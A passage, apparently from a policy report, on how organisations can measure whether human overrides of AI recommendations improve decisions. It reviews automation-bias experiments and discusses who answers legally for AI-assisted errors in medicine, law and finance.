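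> 8. The hospital will test this procedure on a working shift before the software goes live and every six months afterwards. If radiologists cannot complete an override in time, the hospital will suspend the function concerned.

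## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

Once radiologists can override the software, the hospital needs to know whether patients do better when radiologists do so. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that reviewers have stopped looking, and a high rate may mean that reviewers are vigilant or stubborn. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital has to compare decisions with what the patients turned out to have.

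### Four kinds of decision

An override is right if the recommendation was incorrect and wrong if it was correct. The reverse is true for an acceptance. Suppose radiologists in the invented hospital dismiss 900 of the year's 1,425 flags and accept the other 525.

| | Radiologist accepts the flag | Radiologist dismisses the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 455 right acceptances | 20 wrong overrides | 475 |
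| No bleeding | 70 wrong acceptances | 880 right overrides | 950 |
| Total | 525 | 900 | 1,425 |

The radiologists judge 1,335 flags correctly, or 94 per cent, with an override rate of 63 per cent. Suppose exhausted radiologists at another hospital have the same override rate but dismiss 900 flags at random. One flag in three is correct, so they dismiss about 300 real bleeds and get only 54 per cent of their decisions right.

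At that rate, the radiologists' accuracy could in principle be anywhere from 30 to 96 per cent. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the range of possible accuracy is widest when the share of recommendations people follow equals the share that are correct. The two shares are close at the invented hospital, where radiologists accept 37 per cent of flags and 33 per cent of all flags are correct.

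Accuracy can mislead too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 lay people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Participants overrode 30.5 per cent of the advice. They were wrong to override it in 20.8 per cent of all cases and right to in only 9.7 per cent, so they were right about 64 per cent of the time and would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

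Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. They accepted more of the correct advice (74.7 per cent, compared with 69.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent, compared with 41.9). Accuracy was highest in the group that saw both the separate verdicts and explanations. Participants were mostly agreeing more often with a system that was usually right, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy might have wrongly concluded that its reviewers were getting better at catching errors.

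When a person accepts correct advice from an AI, that does not prove the AI helped, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. To find out, an organisation has to record the person's first judgement before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two rates for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. If the first judgement matches the advice, the decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

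In a professional dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the average participant resisted wrong advice 85 per cent of the time but switched to correct advice only 10 per cent. Misleading advice still reduced accuracy from 51 to 44 per cent. These participants needed at least as much help accepting good advice as resisting bad advice.

### When 44 false alarms outweigh one missed bleed

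Compared with accepting every flag, the radiologists' 900 dismissals prevent 880 false alarms and miss 20 bleeds. That is 44 false alarms for each missed bleed, so overriding pays only if

cost of a missed bleed < 44 × cost of acting on a false alarm

If a missed bleed costs £10,000 on average, as in the earlier example, the overrides are worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm costs more than about £227. Paging a team and standing it down probably costs less than that, but stopping a patient's blood thinners and repeating the scan could easily cost more. The same 900 overrides can therefore be worthwhile in one hospital and harmful in another, depending on what each hospital does after a radiologist accepts a flag.

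The hospital can improve the trade-off with a cheaper precaution, such as a second reading of all 900 dismissed flags. At £14 a scan, this would cost £12,600, and it would pay for itself if the second reader found two of the 20 missed bleeds.

The figure of 44 is also an average, and some dismissals are much safer than others. Suppose radiologists were sure about 600 of the dismissals, including two that missed bleeds, and doubtful about the other 300, including 18 that missed bleeds. The sure dismissals prevented 299 false alarms for each missed bleed, and the doubtful ones about 16. If a missed bleed does as much harm as 100 false alarms, overriding does more harm than good overall, even though the sure dismissals are clearly beneficial. The hospital should then let radiologists dismiss flags when they are sure and send the doubtful cases to a second reader.

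Twenty wrong dismissals out of 475 bleeds (4.2 per cent) is plausible. In the Stockholm study, Järlevi and colleagues found eight bleeds out of 176 (4.5 per cent) that both radiologists had missed and at least one AI product had flagged. Those radiologists had not seen the flags, and might have looked again if they had. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, by contrast, attending radiologists missed none of the bleeds that the software flagged. The software also raised 101 false alarms in that study, many with causes a radiologist can recognise, such as thickened membranes, calcium deposits and dense tumours.

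When doctors accept a false alarm from the AI, they examine the patient and soon discover the error. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, the patient may go home, and the hospital may never learn of the error unless someone checks a sample of dismissed flags. Early error counts will therefore tend to make overriding look better than it is.

### Clinicians and tutors given wrong advice

Several recent trials gave professionals advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and decided whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. They handled the first three cases alone and then received AI predictions.

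For conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without it and 50 per cent with its predictions. The researchers made sure that half of the AI-assisted cases contained a potentially harmful prediction, far more than a good product should produce. The 12-point fall therefore measures the damage when advice is wrong, and is a poor guide to the net effect of using the software.

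Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and about 70 per cent did. Physicians given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no group without AI, so we cannot know from it whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

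*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar weakness among educational tutors. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and lay people about 76 per cent. Both groups made more errors on these questions than people who received no AI suggestions.

Physicians did much better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. A panel of five experts had already scored every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommendation.

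These physicians clearly improved on the AI's advice, but it is less certain that the advice improved their decisions. They chose optimally 56.3 per cent of the time with AI and 47.1 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An organisation should compare professionals' final decisions both with the AI's advice and with the decisions they make without AI, because overrides can protect patients from poor software that the organisation would do better not to use at all.

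The sepsis experiment also shows a limit of the four-way count. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a different dose of fluid, and these adjusted plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A log with only two entries, accept and reject, would record the adjusted plans as overrides, with no sign that the advice may have influenced them. Where treatments vary by degree, the log should show how far the final decision is from the recommendation.

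### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the experiment on hiring and lending that the EDPS cites. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

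Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked without AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

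Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, they no longer did. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, yet the AI's bias still affected their choices. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that human oversight has neutralised a system's bias.

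The experiment also shows why an organisation has to decide what makes an override right before it counts how many were right. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, so by that standard most of their overrides were mistakes. If the aim is to treat men and women equally, rejecting the generic AI's recommendation of a man over a woman could be the right decision even if he went on to perform better, but an employer who measures only performance would record that override as wrong.

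The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, though no more with AI than without it. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, a remedy the experiment did not test.

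### Earlier evidence from child welfare, courts and radiology

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an encouraging field study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They could notice that a score did not fit the case because they also had information from the call and from county records.

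*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Courts cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study had to estimate part of the comparison statistically.

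An employer that wanted to let only its own best 10 per cent override would find it hard to identify them. In the head-scan example, if ten radiologists share the 20 wrong dismissals, each has two on average, and the difference between one and three could easily be luck. The hospital would need several years of data or a set of test cases to rank them fairly.

Inexperienced staff may be especially poor at overriding. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 examinations. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, a much larger drop than among very experienced radiologists. The researchers simulated the AI and gave it an unusually high error rate, so these figures do not predict performance with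 a real product.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. The experiments predate today's systems, which could outperform people more often. The results suggest that overrides help most where reviewers have information the software lacks, as the Pennsylvania staff did.

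### Judging before seeing the advice

A professional who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before judging a case were more likely to defer to it, particularly when a language model's explanation came first.

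A randomised trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suggests the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

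These findings are compatible. Deference helps when advice is good, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone did at least as well as the clinicians. The trial included no planted errors, so it was not designed to test whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice protects people from bad advice. A hospital deciding which should come first should therefore consider how often its software is wrong on the relevant cases and how much those errors matter.

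Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. A language model that reads the clinician's answer before giving its own may be repeating that answer. To get an independent second opinion, the hospital should have the software record its answer before it receives the clinician's.

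Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, it provides the initial judgement needed to measure reliance. A hospital could require it for a random share of cases and avoid the extra work on the rest.

### Warning people and withholding doubtful advice

Software could instead warn professionals when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice on each. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

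Three other language models supplied the ratings, so these physicians had extra information as well as a reminder to think. If all the models made the same mistake, the warnings could fail, and a green light on wrong advice might make a physician less likely to override it.

Another option is to hide doubtful advice. Jabbour and colleagues did this for 134 of their clinicians, replacing predictions likely to be wrong with a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI. They seem to have taken the message to mean that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. A hospital should be especially wary of hiding advice on head scans, where a missed bleed may be worse than a false alarm.

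The format of the advice also matters. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose optimally 42.9 per cent of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. The researchers had thought that this format, and another that showed several options to consider, would encourage independent reasoning. Several physicians wrote that disagreeing with a single recommendation made them reassess the patient.

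### Rewards for independent work

People may accept advice they could improve on because checking it is not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out the case alone. The AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>. A correct decision earns a reward *γ*, a wrong one brings a penalty *β*, and working alone costs effort *λ*. The expected payoffs are:

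- accepting: *P*<sub>AI</sub>*γ* − (1 − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)*β*
- working alone: *P*<sub>H</sub>*γ* − (1 − *P*<sub>H</sub>)*β* − *λ*

Rearranging these, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a radiologist would be right 95 per cent of the time, the reward and the penalty are each 10 points, and effort subtracts 2 points. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1, so the radiologist accepts any AI that is right at least 85 per cent of the time. The radiologist does so because the extra accuracy brings too little gain to justify the work, not because of laziness or misinformation.

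That can make sense for the organisation too, since radiologists' time is limited. It becomes a problem when the patient or the hospital has much more at stake than the radiologist. If the reward and penalty were each 100 points, the threshold would rise to 94 per cent.

A workplace makes matters worse if it investigates failed overrides but excuses errors that began with the software, because it then penalises only people who disagree with the AI. If the radiologist in the example faces no penalty for accepting a wrong answer, the threshold drops from 85 to 70 per cent.

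Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus *θ* for people who work out a case alone and get it right. A bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub>, or about 2.1 points in the example, exactly offsets the effort of working alone. The person then accepts the AI's answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p for any image they solved correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p available only when the AI had low confidence.

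| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Average images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed accuracy. Under the flat bonus, many participants claimed to work independently and then submitted the AI's answer. Some had honestly reached the same answer, as careful judges often do, but participants also admitted making false claims for the money. Accuracy fell slightly under the flat bonus, which would have looked like a great success if judged only by how often people accepted the AI's answer.

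The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent on the images where it mattered most, those that people usually classified better than the AI. But participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A hospital cannot leave scans unread to save time, so its staff would have to work longer hours to achieve this improvement.

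The participants were lay people paid pennies, and salaried professionals may respond differently. For a hospital, extra time to read scans where the software is unsure may be a better reward than money. It directly makes careful reading easier and gives nobody a reason to pretend to disagree. The hospital would first need to check that the software's confidence scores are reliable.

### Accountability for accuracy

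In the effort model, holding people accountable for their accuracy raises the stakes without paying them a bonus. In the classic experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. They noticed more of the problems the aid had missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

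A newer experiment with doctors gives weaker support. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians in China to four groups and analysed the results of 96, 24 in each group. All made a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise their answer. The groups differed in what the system told them about how doctors and AI developers shared responsibility.

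| What physicians were told | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician has full responsibility | 59.6% |
| The physician and the developer share it equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they had full responsibility made almost no difference, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about ten. The physicians also faced no real consequences, whereas in a hospital they would have to explain their decisions to somebody.

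Equal responsibility may have reduced physicians' accuracy, though the difference from the control group fell just short of statistical significance. It clearly made their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

Only the reminders shown during disagreements produced a significant gain in accuracy. They may have worked by prompting physicians to look again at the right moment, regardless of what they said about responsibility. The hospital could test this cheaply by showing half its radiologists a neutral message, such as "your reading differs from the software's", and the other half a message about accountability. The test should run for several months, because Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore reminders they see too often.

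## Naming who answers for the outcome

In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they had full responsibility did not make them more accurate. An organisation still needs to name who answers for the outcome, because an injured patient needs someone to claim against and whoever runs the system needs a reason to fix it. If nobody is named in advance, a court will decide after the harm, and a contract signed years earlier may determine who actually pays.

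### Four candidates and one missed bleed

The professional, the deployer (usually the professional's employer), the developer or an insurer could answer for the outcome. The insurer can only provide money, since it has no professional licence to lose and takes no part in the patient's care.

Suppose the software in the invented hospital fails to flag a bleed on an image from an old scanner. The radiologist, who has a target of four minutes a scan, sees no flag, looks briefly and reports the scan as normal. The patient is left disabled and claims £500,000. The developer knew that its software missed more bleeds on images from this type of scanner, and had mentioned this on page 60 of the manual.

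If whoever made the decision should answer for the outcome, that person is the radiologist, who signed the report. This rule is easy to apply and fits the way licences work, but it doesn't account for the four-minute target, which the hospital set.

Another principle is to choose whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Say the old scanner produces 1,000 unflagged scans a year. Second readings at £14 each would cost the hospital £14,000 a year. Retraining the software would cost the developer £200,000 once, or £4,000 for each of the 50 hospitals that use it. On these figures, the developer should answer for the harm. But until the new version arrives, only the hospital can order second readings, and it will do so only if someone there has learned from page 60 that they are needed.

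If liability goes to whoever can pay, it falls on the hospital and its insurer, because the radiologist's savings would not cover the claim and a small developer might go bankrupt. This compensates the patient but does little to protect future patients unless the insurer charges careless hospitals higher premiums.

If responsibility goes to whoever profits most, it falls on the hospital here rather than the developer. The hospital saves about 630 hours a year by reading unflagged scans in four minutes rather than nearly eight and a half. That time is worth £63,000, or £43,000 after the developer's fee of £2 a scan. The developer earns £20,000 a year from those fees, before its costs. The principle is based on fairness, but it is a poor guide to preventing harm, because a developer that gave its software away would owe nothing.

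An organisation can use different principles for different purposes. The hospital can pay the patient because it has the money, then recover some of the loss from the developer because the developer could have fixed the fault. The licensing body cares most about who decided, because it has to judge how carefully the radiologist worked.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. The framework covers decisions, actions and failures that involve AI in care (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA believes doctors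 should not have to be the safeguard against harmful AI when other people make many of the choices about how to build and introduce it.

Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that the AMA wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws along the same lines. The table lists the AMA's demands, as reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), and applies them to the missed bleed.

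| Party | What the AMA wants | The missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if a product injures a patient although they used it as intended | The radiologist has protection only if a four-minute reading counts as intended use |
| Developers | A duty to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose limitations and performance data | The parties would argue over whether page 60 of a manual is disclosure |
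| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a specific product | The hospital answers if its radiologists had to use the software |

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which the customer promises to reimburse the vendor for claims. Even if a law made the developer responsible for a defect, such a clause could pass the cost back to the hospital or the doctor's practice.

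The AMA has long argued for shared liability. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, objecting to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors. He says they would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that the party best able to prevent harm is often the developer, the vendor or whoever bought the technology.

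The weak point in the AMA's proposal is the phrase "as intended", because developers write the instructions. If a developer instructs radiologists to read every scan as though the software were absent, a radiologist who relies on the absence of a flag has not used the product as intended and loses the protection. Legislators could close this loophole by basing the protection on how the hospital used the software, if the developer knew about that use.

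A liability shield for physicians leaves patients with one fewer party to claim against. If the developer cannot pay, the patient may get nothing. The insurance requirement is therefore essential to the proposal, and a state that passed the shield alone would leave patients worse off.

### What hospitals and developers want

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard for a customer to find. This is partly right, because a developer can compare results from 50 hospitals and notice that one type of scanner causes trouble. But the developer usually learns that a particular patient was bleeding only if the hospital reports it.

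AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has asked the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. Bettelheim reports that the group also opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Such regulation also affects compensation, because patients who sue over a defect need the evidence that monitoring produces.

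Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says the companies behind the most advanced models are in a "standoff" with health systems over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He told Tanner that in most US states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals particularly fear that an agent will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

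Developers have often relied on their contracts to avoid liability. In a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former medical examiner, warns that such terms can leave clinicians worse off, because they have agreed in writing that the judgement was theirs alone.

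This defence may be getting weaker. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hilbert was talking about AI cases in general, so a hospital should not assume that a court would set aside the terms of its AI licence.

### Malpractice, the employer's liability and product liability

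In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the professional fell below the required standard of care and that this caused the harm. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that view withstands logical analysis. Following the software is not in itself a defence. Medical Economics (2026) warns that clinicians who passively accept AI output become liable for whatever it contains.

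Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that reasonable practice may come to include AI, and Physicians Practice (2026) discusses when not using it could create liability. A radiologist might then face claims for either following the software or not using it.

An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. In England, a state-run scheme pays claims against National Health Service hospitals, and the doctor rarely pays anything. Many American doctors are independent contractors, which can let the hospital avoid this form of liability.

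This route requires a negligent employee, and software is not an employee. If the radiologist did as well as anyone could in four minutes, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance in setting the target or ignoring the manual.

Product liability is a claim against the developer. In its strict form, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. A 5 per cent miss rate is not obviously a defect, since no test finds every bleed. The patient has a better argument if the software performed much worse on old scanners than the developer's published figures suggested. American developers may reply that they owed a warning only to the doctor and gave one.

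### The EU's new product liability directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes product liability claims over AI easier in the European Union. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software sold on its own.

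Patients must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the patient has shown that they are likely. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption.

When a clinician has followed a bad recommendation, the developer cannot reduce its liability to the patient by showing that an act or omission by someone else, such as the radiologist, also contributed. It would have to seek a contribution from the hospital separately. A contract also cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a licence term like the one in Alabama could not by itself defeat the patient's claim. However, a court may consider a product's instructions when it decides what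 safety people were entitled to expect.

The directive can also treat a deployer as a manufacturer. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, may become liable for the modified product.

The directive will change little for most other professions. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost money through a refused loan, a bad legal argument or a wrong audit opinion has no claim under it.

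In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, an AI liability directive, which would have helped some of these people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless lender or hospital therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

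### How an indemnity clause moves a loss

Suppose an English court finds the hospital and the developer both liable for a patient's £500,000 loss, and sets the hospital's share at 40 per cent and the developer's at 60 per cent. The patient can collect the full amount from either. If the hospital pays it all, it can recover £300,000 from the developer, unless their contract provides otherwise.

| Contract | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
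|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the developer for all claims | £500,000 | £0 |
| The developer indemnifies the hospital for all claims | £0 | £500,000 |
| The same, but a cap limits everything the developer owes the hospital to one year's fees | £480,000 | £20,000 |

The patient receives £500,000 in every row. The European directive would change little here, because it protects the injured person and largely leaves businesses free to divide the loss among themselves.

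The best argument for the AMA's objection is that the second contract also removes the developer's financial reason to fix the software. Retraining it would cost £200,000, and preventing a single claim like this one would save the developer £300,000 without the hospital's indemnity but nothing with it.

The hospital's insurance may also not cover the extra £300,000. Professional indemnity policies often exclude liabilities that the policyholder has only because it accepted them in a contract. The cap in the last row is just as easy to overlook, since the indemnity clause seems to give full protection and the cap may be many pages away.

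ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* advises that indemnities should expressly cover claims over algorithmic bias, and warns that vendors may resist broad ones. A large hospital group can push back, but a small medical practice probably has to accept the standard terms. Physicians Practice reports that liability experts worry practices are adopting tools faster than they understand what they are agreeing to.

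A fairer contract divides the loss by cause, so that each side pays for the things it controls. The developer would cover undisclosed defects, performance below its published figures and faults in updates. The hospital would cover its staffing, training and any use outside the instructions. Lawyers would still argue over cases with several causes.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

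American juries decide many malpractice trials, so their attitude to AI affects what a doctor risks by overriding it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. They did not similarly favour doctors who rejected advice to use an unusual dose.

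A more recent experiment is close to the head-scan example. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. For the bleed, the results were:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
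| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how rarely it misses one | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. When the AI had caught the bleed, nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. In the cancer version, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection. In the bleed version, 50.0 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the AI agreed and 56.3 per cent did when no AI was used, a difference that was not statistically significant.

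These results support the worry that fear of a lawsuit encourages doctors to agree with software. They also suggest that the hospital should be ready to prove its software's error rates in court, because a radiologist who has dismissed a flag looks much less careless once people know that two flags in three are false.

The participants read a short summary and gave their own opinions, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. Most claims settle before trial, and in England a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury.

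### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for submitting precedents invented by AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over citations that ChatGPT made up. The leading English judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, followed in June 2025 and dealt with two cases together.

In one case, a barrister cited five non-existent authorities in a housing claim against a council. She denied having used AI to produce them. The High Court rejected her explanation, but it did not have to establish which tool she had used, because putting false citations before a court was a serious breach either way. In another case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

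The court referred the barrister and the solicitors to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to begin them. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

Making one named person answerable works well for legal citations because a lawyer can look one up in minutes and establish whether the case exists. The lawyer who decides to cite a case is also the person best placed to avoid citing one that doesn't exist. Radiologists have no equivalent check, since a second look at a scan takes as long as the first and can fail in the same way.

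The court also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures against misuse of AI, and warned that it would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

### Senior managers in UK finance

Britain's financial regulators hold a named individual responsible for a whole area of a business. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager, but must prove that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

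TSB's case shows how this works when a supplier's technology fails, although AI was not involved. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed the supplier properly. The bank separately paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

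The manager answered for how he had supervised the supplier, and the firm remained responsible for the failure. A bank that uses AI in lending could divide responsibility the same way. The head of consumer lending would answer for how the bank chose and tested the model and handled complaints, but not for every loan refused.

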